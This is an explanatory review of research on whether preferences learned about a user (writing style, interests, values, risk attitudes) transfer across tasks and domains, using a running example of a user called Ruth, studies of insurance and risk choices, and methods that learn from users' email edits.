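# Transfer of learned user preferences across tasks and domains

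## What it means for a preference to transfer, and how to test it

Personalization means fitting a system's output to the individual user. Online shops do this with purchase records, and language models do it with emails, reviews and old conversations. From this material, a system builds a profile, which is a stored description of the person in words or in the model's parameters. A shop can use a record of the novels a customer bought to suggest another novel, but only measurement can show whether that record also helps predict the customer's choice of holidays or pension.

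Suppose Ruth, an accountant, writes two-line work emails with no greeting. She also writes enthusiastic eight-hundred-word book reviews, mostly of family sagas set in cold places, and nearly always gives five stars. She now asks an assistant to plan a ten-day trip in June, and the assistant must decide which facts about her emails and reviews should change the plan. The short emails may mean that she would like a short plan, or only that she writes to colleagues between meetings. The sagas may mean that she would enjoy Norway, or they may be irrelevant, since people happily read about places they would never pay to visit.

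The emails and reviews are the source setting, where the evidence about Ruth arose, and the holiday is the target task. A preference is what she would choose, or rate higher, among the options on offer. Cross-domain transfer is any improvement on the target task that comes from evidence about the same person in another domain. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) asks whether a summary of someone's behaviour in one domain, such as recommendation, can guide personalization for that person in another, such as dialogue. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a profile, which exists before the request and serves every request alike, from a preference, which belongs to one request and may differ at the next. A person or system has to infer the preference from the profile, and that inference can fail even when every line of the profile is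 true.

### Four things a text can reveal

A person's writing style, which includes length, tone, vocabulary and structure, partly carries over from one setting to another. For *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues collected forum posts, reviews and stories by the same people from a German fan-fiction site and trained models to judge whether two texts had the same author. On pairs of reviews, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed matches and false ones). When one text was a review and the other a forum post, it reached 0.77, although forum posts are hard to attribute even when compared with one another. Longer gaps in time between the two texts lowered F1 by up to 0.21.

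One reason for the losses is that most people have more than one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia text, and used held-out writing to determine how many styles each writer needed. One style was enough for 21 percent of them, 61 percent needed two to four, and the rest needed five or more. Ruth plausibly has an email style and a review style, and neither clearly applies to a holiday plan.

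Style also describes what a person produces, but an assistant has to know what the person wants to receive. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) points out that someone may like concise answers from a chatbot and still write long, discursive emails. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers preferred an AI-written paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. Style also seems to contribute little when a model predicts opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a model predicted people's survey answers from transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. Replacing the transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the wording lowered accuracy from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

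Topical interests are what a person reads, buys and asks about. They are easy to extract, and they transfer between domains about as much as the subject matter overlaps. In *MemoryCD* (2026), people's electronics reviews helped a model predict their ratings of home and kitchen goods, but their book reviews helped little. Ruth's interest in sagas could improve a list of museums in Bergen, but it has little bearing on whether she wants a hotel or a cabin.

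Stable tastes and values, such as a dislike of crowds, thrift, or an appetite for the unfamiliar, are the most useful preferences to learn because they could in principle shape choices in every domain. But they can change over time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed a panel of adults for twelve years and correlated their rank order on each value between surveys, so that 1 would mean nobody had changed places. The average correlation was about 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 across the whole period. According to Lake's *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, the values a person ranks highest change least and may be as stable as personality traits. A profile is therefore more reliable about the two or three things Ruth cares about most than about her position on everything.

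Situations can also limit transfer. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) divides behaviour into stable traits, the identity that a context calls up (employee, parent, friend) and the situation itself. The study used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum and scored for personality traits. After a correction for noise, differences between people accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in those scores, compared with 91 percent when a language model simulated the same people from fixed written descriptions. The 1 percent applies only to traits as they show in single posts, which are a thin sample of anyone's behaviour, and an earlier analysis of the same corpus without the correction put the share at roughly a quarter. Even so, it is risky to store "Ruth is brisk" in a profile when all the evidence for it comes from the office.

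Response habits, meaning how a person uses a scale whatever the question, also transfer. Some people pick the extremes, some pick the midpoint, and some agree with most statements. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* reviews research that found these habits to be stable over time and consistent across the traits a questionnaire measures. They carry over to any task with a rating scale but contribute nothing to a task without one. Ruth's habit of giving five stars helps predict her next rating, but not which of two hotels she would choose. In product reviews the habit is strong enough that *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) subtracts each person's average rating before testing for preference. Without that step, a generous rater's book reviews would improve predictions of the same person's hotel ratings, and the result would look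 like transferred taste.

### How a profile reaches the model

Developers have four common ways to give a language model a person's profile, and *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) compares versions of all four. They can place the person's whole history in the prompt, keeping the most recent items if it does not fit. They can retrieve only the few items most relevant to the current request. They can have a model summarize the person, usually adding some retrieved items. Or they can train a small set of extra parameters on that person's history.

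The choice matters more across domains than within one. A search for items that resemble a holiday request will return Ruth's review of a novel about a cruise and miss the email in which she skips the team outing because big groups tire her. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* that histories and written profiles can carry the old domain's topics and wording into the new one, and that trained parameters can mix a lasting preference with the form it took in the old domain. Their method stores the person's stable preferences in a readable prompt and the new domain's conventions in a few trained vectors, so the same preference can be expressed differently in each domain.

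### The comparisons a sound test needs

If an assistant reads Ruth's reviews and then proposes the trip she would have picked, this proves very little, because most people might have picked it. A hypothetical experiment could instead ask several hundred people to choose between pairs of holidays and have a model predict each choice. The scores below are invented.

| Comparison | What the prediction rests on | Correct |
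|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | Nothing about the person beyond demographics | 52% |
| Majority answer | The most common choice, for everyone | 54% |
| Same-domain evidence | The person's past trips | 72% |
| Other-domain evidence | The person's book reviews | 57% |
| Other-person control | A different person's book reviews | 55% |
| Retest ceiling | The person's own choices, made again two weeks later | 82% |

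Scores are misleading without baselines. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that participant's responses in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no personal information, and 0.746 for a model given only demographics. The choice of measure also matters. When Peng and colleagues tested how well the model ordered people on each question, the correlation was 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.197 with the full answers. The full answers therefore held some information about how people differ that the accuracy score did not show. A correlation across questions for one person is no substitute for this measure, because it is usually much higher simply because nearly everyone agrees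 with some statements.

A no-context baseline can exaggerate the benefit of context if the model was trained with context. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a model to sort news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. Blanking out the history at test time lowered the score by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained without any history trailed by only 2.3 points. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from removing an input that the first model had been trained to use.

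The majority answer belongs in the table because a model with no context about a person can do worse than a constant guess. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examined 54 people's views on three policy questions. A model given only demographics inferred their stances correctly 58.49 percent of the time, while the most common answer was right 65.77 percent of the time. A system could therefore gain about seven points over the no-context baseline just by learning what people in general think. Li and colleagues ran all six comparisons on real participants, which is rare, although only 13 people remained in their retest.

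The other-person control is the comparison that researchers most often get wrong. It replaces a user's history with somebody else's, and if the score holds up, the user's identity did not matter. But a stranger's history also covers other subjects, so a drop in the score may come from the change of subject. When Romanova and colleagues swapped in a random user's articles, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. It fell by 3.6 points with a similar user's articles, and by 0.9 with a made-up history, assembled from other people's articles to match the original in category and content. The category labels of the six articles, without their text, reproduced 86 percent of the gap between a user's own history and a random one. For users who were not in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

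*Less Is Personal* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When it replaced users' profiles with those of strangers who had similar content, its index of output quality fell only from 100.0 to 99.1. A finer measure, how much the profile raises the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token. This suggests that the users' own profiles held some personal information, most of which did not affect the quality score. A fair control takes its replacement history from someone with similar content. Even that control cannot account for response habits, which are as personal as tastes, so a test that uses ratings has to remove their effect separately.

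### Two ratios

Two ratios make results comparable between studies. The retained share is the fraction of the benefit of same-domain evidence that remains when the evidence comes from elsewhere:

Retained share = (cross-domain score − no-context score) / (same-domain score − no-context score)

With the invented scores, this is (57 − 52) / (72 − 52), so book reviews give 25 percent of the improvement that past trips give. In the other-person control, a stranger's book reviews raise the score to 55, which means only two of the five points depend on whose reviews they are.

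The ratio is negative when evidence from another domain lowers the score, and it is unstable when the same-domain benefit is small. If past trips had added only one point, a half-point change in the cross-domain score would change the retained share by 50 percentage points.

Gap closed measures how far a system has come from a baseline towards the person's own consistency:

Gap closed = (score − baseline) / (retest ceiling − baseline)

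Past trips close 67 percent of the gap, (72 − 52) / (82 − 52), and book reviews close 17 percent. The figure for book reviews drops to about 11 percent, (57 − 54) / (82 − 54), when the baseline is the majority answer, which is harder to beat.

Many studies instead divide the score by the retest ceiling and report "normalized accuracy", which makes the results look much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey for simulations that used interviews, compared with 0.74 for those that used demographics alone. On the stricter measure, the interviews closed (0.83 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 35 percent, of the gap between demographics alone and the retest ceiling.

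For error measures, lower is better, so the order of each subtraction reverses. If the average error is 0.50 points for a baseline, 0.40 for a system and 0.30 for people's own retest, the system has closed (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.30), or half, of the gap.

Retest agreement measures how noisy a person's answers are, but it is only loosely a ceiling on accuracy, because a good predictor can exceed it when the person wavers. Suppose Ruth would choose Norway over Portugal 80 percent of the time, with each choice independent of the others. Two of her answers would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, yet a system that always predicts Norway would be right 80 percent of the time.

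### Synthetic users

All of this assumes real people, but much of the research uses synthetic users, whose preferences a researcher or a language model assigns. Synthetic users are inexpensive, and the correct answer is always known, but they can make a test of transfer circular. If the same hidden trait generates both a synthetic user's source text and the correct answer on the target task, the text predicts the answer because someone built the data that way.

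In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated preferences and questions in 20 domains from high or low levels of five personality traits. Without any preferences, a model answered 25.75 percent of the four-option questions correctly, which is about chance. With preferences from other domains that shared the question's trait, it answered 63 percent correctly. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a trait and apply it in another domain. The data cannot show whether introverts' taste in films really predicts their taste in holidays, because the generating procedure assumed that it does.

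The VIBE-Bench data of Jiang and colleagues have a firmer empirical basis, since published research links personality to the ways people handle distress. But those links are correlations of varying size and direction, and the benchmark turns these average tendencies into a fixed list of suitable strategies for each trait, which every synthetic user follows. Failure on such a test is still informative, because a model that cannot make the inference when the link is guaranteed is unlikely to make it when the link is weak.

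Models also have more trouble interpreting real conversations than synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract facts about users from both kinds of conversation and asked human annotators to check them. The annotators found fault with an additional 22 percent of the facts when the conversations were real. Overgeneralization explained more than half of the doubtful cases. For example, after a single translation request, the model recorded that the user "is learning French". In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study with real users exposed errors that language-model judges had missed, and the paper treats simulated benchmarks as preliminary tests only.

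## Insurance, pension and risk choices: how consistent people are themselves

A person's preferences may not carry over from one domain to another, in which case no model can transfer them, however much data it has. Attitudes to risk are a good test because economists and psychologists have compared the same people's risk taking across many domains. Standard economic models assume that each person has a single level of risk aversion that applies to all their financial decisions.

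### Six choices by the same employees

In *How General Are Risk Preferences*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) examined that assumption using the records of 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer. In 2004 the company replaced its health, prescription-drug and dental plans, so these employees had to choose new ones. They also chose short-term and long-term disability cover, and decided how much of their 401(k) (employer pension) contributions to put into the safest funds.

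Within each domain, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. Under the riskiest health plan, a family paid the first $3,000 of its yearly costs, while the safest plan had no deductible. Einav and colleagues could therefore rank the options from riskiest to safest without estimating anyone's attitude to risk. They then used rank correlations to check whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one domain also did so in the others. A correlation of 0 would mean that employees' rankings in two domains were unrelated.

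| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Prescription drugs and dental | 0.28 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Health and pension | 0.06 |
| Long-term disability and pension | 0.03 |

The average correlation across all fifteen pairs was 0.19. Poor health could explain some of this correlation, since people who expect large bills want more cover of every kind. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims, the average correlation on a closely related measure fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

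A habit of buying the fullest cover is harder to rule out. All five insurance choices appeared on one worksheet, and about 26 percent of employees took the safest option in every one, which may reflect either caution or habit. Old, neglected pension decisions do not seem to explain the weak link between insurance and pension choices, because the link was no stronger among recent hires, who had made all six choices within two years. It was somewhat stronger among well-paid employees (0.07 between health and pension, against 0.03 for the lowest paid), perhaps because they made fewer mistakes when turning their preferences into choices.

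Small correlations between choices can still be useful if the alternative predictors are worse. An employee's other five choices explained 22.7 percent of the variation in health plan choice, while demographics such as age, sex, pay and job tenure explained 3.7 percent. Without drug cover, the choice most closely related to health cover, the remaining choices still explained 8.2 percent. For every kind of insurance, the other choices explained at least four times as much as demographics. Demographics predicted the pension allocation better, however, explaining 4.3 percent of the variation, while the five insurance choices explained 0.4 percent.

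The data also include a kind of retest, because the same employees had picked a health plan from an older menu in 2003. Those choices correlated at only 0.20 with their choices in 2004. On the same measure, health and drug choices made together in 2004 correlated at 0.45. When the menu stayed the same from 2004 to 2005, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.9, which Einav and colleagues attribute to inertia. A retest ceiling can therefore be very high just because people leave a decision alone, in which case it greatly overstates how predictable they will be when they have to decide again.

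Even perfectly consistent people would not be expected to produce correlations of 1 here, because a choice hardly separates the cautious from the bold when one plan is so cheap that nearly everybody takes it. Einav and colleagues therefore also asked how many employees could have made all six choices with a single level of risk aversion. The share was about 30 percent when the model could shift everyone's caution in a given domain by the same amount. It was below 10 percent without that adjustment and 28 percent when only the pension was adjusted. A person's risk aversion relative to others thus carried over across domains better than the absolute amount of risk they would accept.

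### One attitude to risk or several

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, studied risk taking beyond insurance and pensions. In a day-long session, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 completed 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes, such as willingness to take risks with health or money. Nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly for real money, in which people chose between lotteries or pumped up a simulated balloon. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

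Frey and colleagues then fitted a model that divides the variation in each measure into a part common to the whole set, a part common to a few similar measures, and a remainder. The two common parts accounted for 31 percent of the variation. A general factor, which they call R, accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. Seven narrower factors accounted for the rest: five for health, financial, recreational, traffic and workplace risks, one for impulsivity, and one for choices between lotteries. Similar models of intelligence tests explain about half of the variation. R was very stable, however. When 109 people repeated the session six months later, their two R scores correlated at 0.85.

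The general factor explained almost nothing about behaviour in the tasks. On average, self-reported attitudes correlated with each other at 0.20, behavioural tasks with each other at 0.08, and attitudes with tasks at 0.06. The tasks were also less repeatable, with an average retest correlation of 0.46 against 0.68 for the attitudes, but the gap in correlations between measures remained after correcting for this.

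Attitudes predicted risky habits better, at 0.13. Since people reported both themselves, a flattering or gloomy self-image could explain some of the agreement, though Frey and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. They cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from other people, and behavioural tasks at only about 0.1. The gap matters for any system that learns from what people say, including the models in a later section that are meant to predict choices in money games from interviews.

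Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, had reached the more sceptical conclusion that risk taking is highly domain-specific. They asked American undergraduates how likely they were to do risky things in five domains: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. For 116 students, they counted a score more than one standard deviation above the average as risk-seeking and a score more than one below it as risk-averse. Only four students were risk-seeking in all five domains, and none were risk-averse in all five.

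The same counts can also be read as showing some consistency across domains. Only about one student in six was risk-averse in any given domain, so requiring risk aversion in all five is a very strict test. Only two of the 116 students were risk-seeking in one domain and risk-averse in another, compared with about 30 expected if the domains were unrelated. The average correlation between domains was 0.44 in the first sample and 0.26 in a later one with a revised questionnaire.

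In the later sample, domains with similar subjects were not always the most strongly correlated. Gambling and investing both involve money, but their correlation (0.33) was weaker than that between gambling and ethical risks (0.56). People more willing to gamble were, if anything, slightly less willing to take social risks, such as voicing an unpopular opinion (−0.15).

Weber and colleagues explain the differences between domains by what people believe about each activity. In their model, a person's preference for an activity is

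Preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

where a and b are the weights that the person gives to benefit and risk, and c is a constant. Somebody may go skydiving and avoid shares because skydiving seems thrilling and fairly safe, and shares seem dull and dangerous. Depending on the domain, beliefs about benefit and risk explained 36 to 50 percent of the variation in a student's answers. With those beliefs taken into account, nearly every student either disliked risk or was indifferent to it, in every domain.

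This kind of consistency does little to distinguish one person from another. How strongly a student disliked risk in one domain did not correlate with how strongly they disliked it in another. If the same holds for Ruth, "Ruth is cautious" is a poor entry for her profile. A more useful entry would record what she thinks could go wrong on a ferry and how much she would enjoy the crossing.

Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, tested a shorter questionnaire on 359 people. Risk taking varied about seven times as much between one person's five domains as between people. Some of this variation is probably common to everyone, so it limits transfer less than its size suggests. In the 2002 data, for example, both men and women were much more willing to take social risks than ethical ones. A difference that everyone shares doesn't change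 how people rank, so it doesn't affect predictions of who will take more risk than whom.

### Traits, situations and averages

Psychologists had by then argued about such results for decades. In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) attacked how the field had looked for personality. Mischel later recounted that, since a 1928 study of conscientiousness in schoolchildren, researchers had assumed that a trait would produce a stable ranking, with the most conscientious child in one situation also the most conscientious in the next. The rankings turned out to be much less stable. Mischel concluded that researchers had been looking in the wrong places, and that an account of personality had to include the situation and what it means to the person in it. The argument became known as the person-situation debate. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, situationists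 hold that traits can predict what someone will do only to a very limited extent.

The main reply to Mischel was that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Tiredness, company and luck all affect what someone does on one occasion, but their effects largely cancel out over many. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* makes this case, citing Epstein's 1979 demonstration that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. On this view, Mischel's critics could accept the low correlations between single acts and still believe in traits.

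The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. Suppose that any two single choices in a domain have the same correlation r across people. If a researcher averages k choices, and then averages another k choices by the same people, the two averages will correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose several hundred people repeatedly choose between a familiar restaurant and an unfamiliar one, and any two of these choices correlate at 0.20, as Alcoa employees' health insurance choices did from one menu to the next. One choice then predicts another only weakly. But the average of ten choices correlates with the average of another ten at 10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20), or 0.71, even though people are no more consistent from one choice to the next.

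An assistant usually has a harder task because, even with plenty of evidence about Ruth, it has to predict a single choice, whose noise isn't averaged out. The correlation between an average of k choices and one further choice is √k × r / √(1 + (k − 1) × r), which can never exceed √r, or 0.45 here.

The evidence may also come from another domain. For example, holiday choices might correlate at 0.20 with one another but at only 0.05 with restaurant choices, about as weakly as Alcoa employees' insurance and pension choices were related. The two right-hand columns of this table replace the r in the numerator of each formula with 0.05.

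| Restaurant choices averaged | Average of as many other restaurant choices | One other restaurant choice | Average of as many holiday choices | One holiday choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The average for restaurants and the average for holidays can never correlate above 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, however many choices go into them. Averaging more choices reduces noise but doesn't strengthen the weak underlying relationship between the two domains.

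Real data show the same limit. Frey and colleagues obtained a very repeatable score by combining many self-reports, but combining several lottery tasks improved repeatability very little. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared hundreds of risk measures in long-running surveys with 460,333 respondents. The average correlation was 0.17 between any two measures, 0.41 between two self-reported attitudes, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds, such as an attitude and a behavioural task. Sharing a domain explained 11.2 percent of the variation in these correlations, more than any other feature, while the reliability of the measures explained less than 1 percent. Noise is therefore not the main reason the measures disagree, and longer questionnaires would not make them agree.

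People are somewhat consistent across domains, but usually not enough to predict a single decision. A profile built from many observations is more likely to predict how adventurous Ruth's holidays will be over ten years than where she will want to go in June. For predicting the June trip, the domain of the evidence matters more than the amount. Given the correlations in the example, one earlier holiday choice correlates with the next at 0.20, while restaurant choices, however many are combined, can correlate with it at no more than 0.11.

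## Emails and workplace messages: from how people write to which replies they want

If the domain of the evidence matters so much, preferences should transfer most easily between similar tasks, such as writing one email and the next. Writing assistants also have plenty to learn from, because people often correct their drafts. In every study in this section, the target task involves communication: a summary, an email, a reply to a colleague, a chat with a bot, or the choice of which email to hand to an assistant. The studies test whether preferences transfer from one kind of message to another, and whether how a person writes helps predict which text they want. They can't show whether Ruth's emails help predict her holidays.

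### Learning from a user's edits

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that learns from its user's corrections. They called the method CIPHER and tested it in a framework they called PRELUDE.

Suppose Ruth gives such an assistant some notes and asks for an email to her manager. The assistant converts the notes into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and finds the past requests with the closest vectors. Each past request is stored with a short description of a preference, such as "brief, no greeting". A language model merges these descriptions into one and writes a draft to fit, which Ruth then edits. If she changes almost nothing, the assistant stores the merged description with the new request. If she changes more, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description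 that would explain her edits. The measure of her editing effort is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) she would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version.

The user in these experiments was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, acting on preferences that Gao and colleagues had written. It wanted something different for each type of document:

| Document | What the simulated user wanted |
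|---|---|
| News article to summarize | A playful story for young children |
| Reddit post to summarize | A brief, emotional text in the second person |
| Wikipedia page to summarize | Brief bullet points |
| Film review to summarize | Direct questions and answers |
| Email about a personal problem | Informal and short, with no closing |
| Email summarizing a research paper | Structured and respectful, with a professional greeting and closing |

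Gao and colleagues never told the assistant which type of document it had. They therefore assumed that preferences do not carry over freely between document types, and a method scores better in their test if it keeps those preferences separate. The next table gives the total amount of editing over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs, for the best version of each method.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
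|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, learned in the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The correct preference, given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using a single preference description for all documents meant that summaries needed 20 to 35 percent more editing than with no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a description commits the model to one style, and that a wrong style takes more work to undo than the model's neutral default. The same approach reduced the editing of emails by 14 to 21 percent, perhaps because the preferences for different emails had more in common. CIPHER did much better on both tasks. With the correct preference as the upper limit instead of the retest ceiling, it closed 37 percent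 of the gap for summaries and 78 percent for emails.

These results show how much performance suffers when a system applies one preference everywhere to a user who has several, a problem that also arises with chat assistants that remember their users. They don't show how much real preferences vary between documents, because the researchers set that variation in advance. PRELUDE also makes similar requests easier to find than they might be in practice, because the subject matter reveals the type of document and the type determines the preference. Ruth might write to her manager and to a friend about the same late invoice, and a search by content would treat the two emails as nearly identical even though she might want them written differently.

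Interviews with email writers suggest that some preferences carry over widely and others only to similar recipients. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write difficult emails with existing AI tools. Some habits applied to every email. One participant always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting, and another always cut wordy explanations. Other choices depended on the recipient. The participant who cut explanations used a similar tone with similar colleagues, but took a different, consistent approach when asking strangers for help.

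Yao and colleagues then built a tool that lets people save the settings behind a successful email under a label such as "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors" and apply them to the next email of that kind. The tool keeps some settings, such as the difference in rank, and changes others, such as the purpose of the message. In a test with 16 people, reusing saved settings cut email setup time by 58.5 percent. This is more evidence that reuse is convenient than that the tool infers preferences accurately, because the writers decided where a saved preference applied.

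### Learning from writing samples

A draft influences the person who edits it, so the edits may show only what that person thought was worth fixing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) proposes PROSE, a method that instead learns from texts the user wrote on their own.

PROSE adds two steps to CIPHER's procedure. The first is iterative refinement, in which the model attempts the same writing task as the user, guided by its current description of the user's preferences. It compares its text with the user's, revises the description, and tries again, up to five times. In the second step, the model splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against several of the user's earlier texts, from −2 if a text contradicts it to 2 if a text confirms it. PROSE then removes parts with a low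 average score. This eliminated claims that fitted only one text, such as a supposed wish to "include personal details about characters".

Before testing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined PRELUDE. They gave models every possible subset of the correct preferences and checked whether more accurate preferences led to less editing. The correlation was only −0.43. One reason is that PRELUDE counts a description as correct if it resembles the right document type's preferences more than any other type's, so a half-right description can score as well as a perfect one. Another is that two drafts written from identical preferences can need very different amounts of editing. Similarly, of the four versions of CIPHER that Gao and colleagues tested on emails, the one whose drafts needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions.

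The preferences themselves were another weakness. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of the five preference sets for summaries, and some preferences, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway. An assistant could satisfy such preferences without learning anything about the user.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, PLUME, with more distinct preferences and a user who writes every text from scratch. A language model scores how clearly the assistant's text shows each preference, from −2 to 2. With the new measures, the correlation between the accuracy of the inferred preferences and the quality of the writing rose to 0.73. The user is still synthetic, since GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, writes all the samples. PLUME as tested also treats each type of document as a separate user whom the assistant can identify. This makes it a cleaner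 test of inference, but it doesn't test whether a preference carries over from one type of document to another.

The scores below are averages over four language models acting as the assistant. The last column shows where each method falls between having no preferences and having the correct ones.

| What the assistant used | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
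| A procedure like CIPHER's, with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's past texts, with no description | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and past texts together | 1.49 | 88% |
| The correct preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

The reported gain of 33 percent over CIPHER is the difference between 73 and 40 on this scale. About 21 of those 33 points came from better-worded prompts and 12 from the new procedure. The check against several samples contributed less than two points, partly because the claims it removed had rarely done harm.

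On average, PROSE did worse than showing the model the user's past texts. Adding PROSE to those texts raised scores by about 4 points on average across the four models, and by up to 9 points with GPT-4o as the assistant. Descriptions are still practical because the user can read and correct them, and they need about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the texts. They may also matter more when the domain changes. In PLUME, the past texts are always of the same type as the new task, so copying their format helps, but the format of Ruth's emails would be of little use in planning a trip.

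Sixteen people compared the outputs in blind pairs. They preferred PROSE combined with past texts over CIPHER in 92 percent of comparisons, and over past texts alone in 69 percent. But the texts followed the benchmark's preferences, so they were not judging what an assistant had learned about them.

### Simulated users and real ones

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports two runs of a simplified version of PRELUDE, the first with GPT-4o as the user and the second with people. The user received summaries of Wikipedia articles and edited them for an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One assistant learned nothing, another saw the user's five latest edits, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

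With simulated users, both learning methods beat the non-learning assistant after a single example, then stopped improving. With people, the assistant that saw past edits did not improve significantly over ten articles. The one with the running list did, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to edit mostly by cutting sentences rather than rewording them. Gröner and Chiou suspect that these people were tired, since this version was also the slowest to load. They conclude that neither method benefited real users.

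The simulated users were easier to learn from because their edits were more extreme and more consistent. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after GPT-4o revised them, compared with 88 after a person did. The assistant recorded that people shortened its summaries, but not by how much, and its next summaries were no shorter.

This experiment was small, with 30 of 76 recruits remaining after Gröner and Chiou removed those who dropped out, rushed, or left the first summary unchanged. The methods also lacked CIPHER's search for similar requests, so the null result does not apply directly to CIPHER. But the experiment exposes a problem with any system that learns from edits, since a reader may leave a draft unchanged because it is excellent or because they have given up. People rated how appropriate each summary was before they edited it, and those ratings correlated at only −0.32 with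 the amount of editing.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) keeps the simulated users but adds "weak" ones, who act on only some of their preferences in any round. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on clinicians' edits to AI-written medical notes, warns against treating every real edit as a correct example to learn from. If Ruth deletes a paragraph five minutes before a meeting, it may be because she is short of time, not because she dislikes the paragraph.

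### Twenty employees and the replies that sound like them

In ASPECT, Shang and colleagues used real workplace data and asked the people it came from to judge the results. Twenty employees of one large organization each exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. A language model searched this material for behaviour relevant to each of 23 traits in the Communication Styles Inventory, an established questionnaire. The model then used this evidence to rate each employee from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot." The employees rated themselves on the same statements, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings.

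The two ratings matched exactly in 23.8 percent of pairs, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and differed by 1.39 points on average. Rating every statement a 3 would produce an average error of 1.2 if people used the five answers equally often, so the model's ratings were poor in absolute terms.

The model's ratings looked better as a ranking of each person's own traits. Within one employee, they correlated with the self-ratings at 0.39 across the statements and at 0.72 across the questionnaire's six broad dimensions. Much of this may reflect what employees have in common, as in any within-person correlation, so a better test is whether the ratings distinguish employees from one another. Across employees, the correlations for the six dimensions ranged from −0.03 to 0.48 and averaged about 0.25. With 20 people, any correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, and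 only expressiveness exceeded that.

Shang and colleagues tried to rule out response habits by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread. They report that the correlations within people stayed the same to three decimals, but those correlations could not have changed, because rescaling all of one person's ratings together leaves their pattern intact.

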